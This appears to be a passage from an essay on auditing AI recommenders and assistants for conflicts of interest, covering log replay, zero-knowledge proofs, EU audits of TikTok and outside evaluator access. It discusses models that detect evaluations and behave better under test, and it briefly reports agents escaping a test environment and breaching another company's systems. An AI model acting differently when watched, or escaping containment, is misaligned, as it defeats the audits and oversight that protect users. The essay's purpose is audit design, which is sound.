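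Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. An AI model might do something similar without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. A model that has learned to be careful in situations that look like tests could recommend products more fairly to an auditor than to customers.

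An auditor should make her tests look like ordinary use, because a system might recognize them otherwise. With the regulator's permission, she can open accounts under other people's names and ask for recommendations without notice. She should keep some of these accounts for a long time, since a system may treat new customers better than loyal ones. For an assistant, she can reuse real customers' questions, with their consent, instead of writing neat fictional ones.

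She can also work backward from what customers received:

1. The auditor picks past recommendations at random from the live logs, without telling the firm in advance which ones.
2. She runs the same cases on her copy of the system and compares the results.
3. She checks the logged recommendations against clients' account statements.

If the live system had used a λ of 0.30 but switched to 0 whenever it detected a test, the logs would show Fund B for clients for whom the auditor's copy recommends Fund A. The firm could hide this only by altering the logs, which then wouldn't match the statements. If it had altered 1 percent of the entries, a random check of 300 entries would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered entry. An assistant's answers vary, so the auditor would compare how often each product appears instead of matching individual answers.

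The match shows that her other tests, such as swapping the payments, apply to the system that clients use, but only if the copy behaves the same way in those tests as it does when replaying real cases. She should therefore mix the tests in with the replayed cases. The match doesn't show that the system is fair, because a system that favors Fund B both in use and in her copy would also match.

### Proving which model is running

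A firm could also use cryptography to show that it hasn't switched models since the audit. It would start by publishing a *hash* of the model, a short code calculated from all the numbers in it. Changing even one number would almost certainly change the hash, so the auditor could later use it to check whether a file is the one she tested.

That still doesn't show which file produced a client's recommendation. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the firm prove, without revealing the model, that an output came from the model it committed to. This should be practical for a short formula such as the robo-adviser's, but language models are much harder. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer methods may well be faster, but leading commercial models are probably far larger.

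The firm could record a commitment to each answer when sending it, and later prove only the answers the auditor picks at random. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take about 250 hours of computing, which a large company could easily manage.

If a proof covers the model but not the menu of funds or the hidden instructions, the firm can still change either one freely. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a method in 2024 that also lets a company prove facts about its training data, but they demonstrated it on simple recommendation systems and image classifiers. No proof of this kind would have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. For now, replaying logged cases costs less and catches more problems.

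### Audits that already exist

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. They found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and lacked technical depth. KPMG, for instance, lacked evidence about changes to TikTok's systems.

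The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. Solarova and colleagues argue that this suits a ledger or an approval process, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but not a recommendation system that keeps responding to its users. They propose using simulated users to see what the system recommends, which would have helped with one problem they describe, the unreliability of TikTok's own explanations. In a separate study, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

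Even with better methods, these audits wouldn't test whether a recommender serves the platform over its users. The rules that Solarova and colleagues examined require platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and give users some control over those criteria. A platform could meet both requirements and still rank videos by the advertising revenue they bring in.

The DSA's rules on risk come closer. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the law (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). For example, the more videos a user watches about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The Commission accused TikTok of failing both to assess this risk adequately and to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

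Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that an official said the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. TikTok can still respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue. The case came from the Commission's own investigation, but TikTok had identified some of the problems in its risk assessments, much as Schwab and Robinhood had measured the harm to their customers. Because the case concerns harm to users' mental health, the Commission doesn't have to show how much TikTok earned from the recommendations that caused the harm.

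The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms to study such risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Platforms have sometimes resisted giving researchers even public data, and the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly for doing so. Access to internal data could eventually produce good evidence on rankings because the researchers don't work for the platform, but they can request it only to study the risks the law covers.

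Brokers' reviews of the prices their customers get are the best existing model for an audit of loyalty. FINRA requires brokers that don't review every order individually to compare execution quality across trading venues at least once a quarter. Brokers have a clear measure of customer benefit and good data on the alternatives. The weakness is that brokers review themselves, as Robinhood did while its customers were losing money.

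AI companies gave outside evaluators much more access in late 2026, but they had given little before. In August, three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

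Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

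An auditor checking whether an assistant serves its operator over its user would need access like METR's, but these arrangements are about safety. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk for such audits to cover: misuse, unintended behavior, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An assistant that a company deliberately trained to favor its own products doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

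Safety auditors can't yet rule out significant deception by the company they are auditing. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and write that neither of the top two is feasible yet. Only the highest would let auditors rule out such deception. Auditing a robo-adviser's formula should be much easier than auditing a leading AI model, so a high level of assurance may be possible sooner for robo-advisers.

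### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the firm also has a conflict of interest, because the firm can hire someone else next year if she is strict. The SEC considered allowing or requiring independent analysts to check firms' compliance, and warned that competition for firms' business could cause a "race to the bottom" in quality. It also thought specialists might be more objective and know more about complicated software than a small adviser does. Its proposal didn't prohibit outside analysis, but the SEC asked whether analysts should need credentials, and whether a firm could rely on an analysis by the company that sold it the software. A firm shouldn't rely on such an analysis without further checks, since the seller wants to keep the customer.

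Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardizing their contracts so that companies can't shop for favorable terms, and requiring a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modeled on the one for auditors of US public companies. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and funding auditors publicly as options that regulators have overlooked.

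All of these would help, but the most direct fix is to stop the firm from choosing its auditor. Firms could pay a fee into a common pool, and the regulator could assign each one an auditor from an approved list. The auditor would then earn the same whatever she found. This works for the same reason as paying the robo-adviser's firm equally for every investment fund. But it relies on the regulator to choose well, and a regulator under political pressure might not.

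### Trade secrets and small firms

Companies have good reasons to protect their models from competitors who would like to copy them. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Tests usually do work better than reading code for measuring how often the firm's interest changes a recommendation, but Google's claim doesn't hold for finding a rule that affects one account in 10,000.

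Secrecy is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the auditor can inspect the material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe setups in which she can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors already see contracts that the companies they audit would never publish. The public needs to know how much the firm's interest affected clients, not what each fund company paid.

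The SEC recognized that compliance costs don't shrink much with a firm's size, so small firms have fewer clients to spread them over. But many small advisers license their software and could share the cost of auditing it. If an audit costs $300,000 and 200 advisers use the program, each would pay $1,500.

The shared audit couldn't cover each adviser's own menu, settings and payments, so each adviser would need a smaller check of those choices. A program that was neutral when the developer released it might become biased once an adviser removes the cheapest funds. This fits Lange's view that when several companies control an assistant, each owes users a duty for the part it controls. Advisers that use only simple spreadsheets should need very little checking, and the SEC would have let them list all their spreadsheets as a single entry in their records.

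### What an audit that finds nothing would justify

Suppose the auditor replays 10,000 random cases from March and they all match the logs. Next she swaps the funds' payments in each case, then their names, and no recommendation changes. She can be 95 percent confident that each kind of swap would have changed fewer than 3 in 10,000 of that month's recommendations.

The auditor can fairly report that the firm's payments and brands had little or no effect on what clients were told in March. She can't report that the system has no conflict of interest, because it might give the firm's interests a small weight, λ, without changing any picks. She also can't say that clients got the best funds unless she has checked the menu of funds and compared the system's predicted returns with reliable figures. If she and the firm rely on the same flawed sales data, they'll make the same mistake.

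The auditor's report should say what access she had, since finding nothing in a week of chatting with an assistant is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in its logs, code and contracts. It should also say when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For the robo-adviser, that could happen when the firm updates the model, changes the menu or signs a new contract with a fund company. A new contract is easy to miss because it doesn't change the software. But if it raises what Fund B pays from 40 basis points to 60, the robo-adviser would start moving clients out of Fund A, even though its λ of 0.25 had never cost a client anything before.
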